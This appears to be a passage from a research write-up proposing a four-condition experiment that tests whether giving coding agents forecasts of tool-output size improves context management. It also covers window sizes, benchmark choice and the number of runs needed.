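Planning with bad forecasts could do harm. An agent that overestimates the length of an output may skip a file it needs or stop early, as models with context anxiety do. For ordinary coding in a large window, output limits, offloading and clearing are probably enough. The case for planning is stronger when the window is small, when steps take a lot of time or compute to repeat, or when the agent has to compare more material at once than will fit.

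An experiment could test this by running the same model on the same tasks, with the same spending limit, under four conditions:

1. The harness offloads large outputs, clears and compacts old text, and keeps a searchable history.
2. It also gives the agent an estimated output size for each action it is considering, with instructions to plan around it.
3. It gives the true size instead, which the researchers find by first running the action on a copy of the environment.
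4. It gives sizes that belong to other actions.

If true sizes don't improve on the first condition, knowing sizes in advance adds little to good context management. If true sizes help but estimates don't, forecasting is the obstacle. The fourth condition shows whether the instructions alone make agents more careful.

The researchers should repeat the comparison with windows of different sizes, and with tool calls that are free or expensive to repeat. LOCA-bench would be a suitable starting point because its databases are easy to copy and enlarge, but its usual 75 runs per setting would be too few. If agents solve about half the tasks, reliably detecting a five-percentage-point difference takes roughly 1,600 independent runs per condition, though comparing results on the same tasks could reduce that number.
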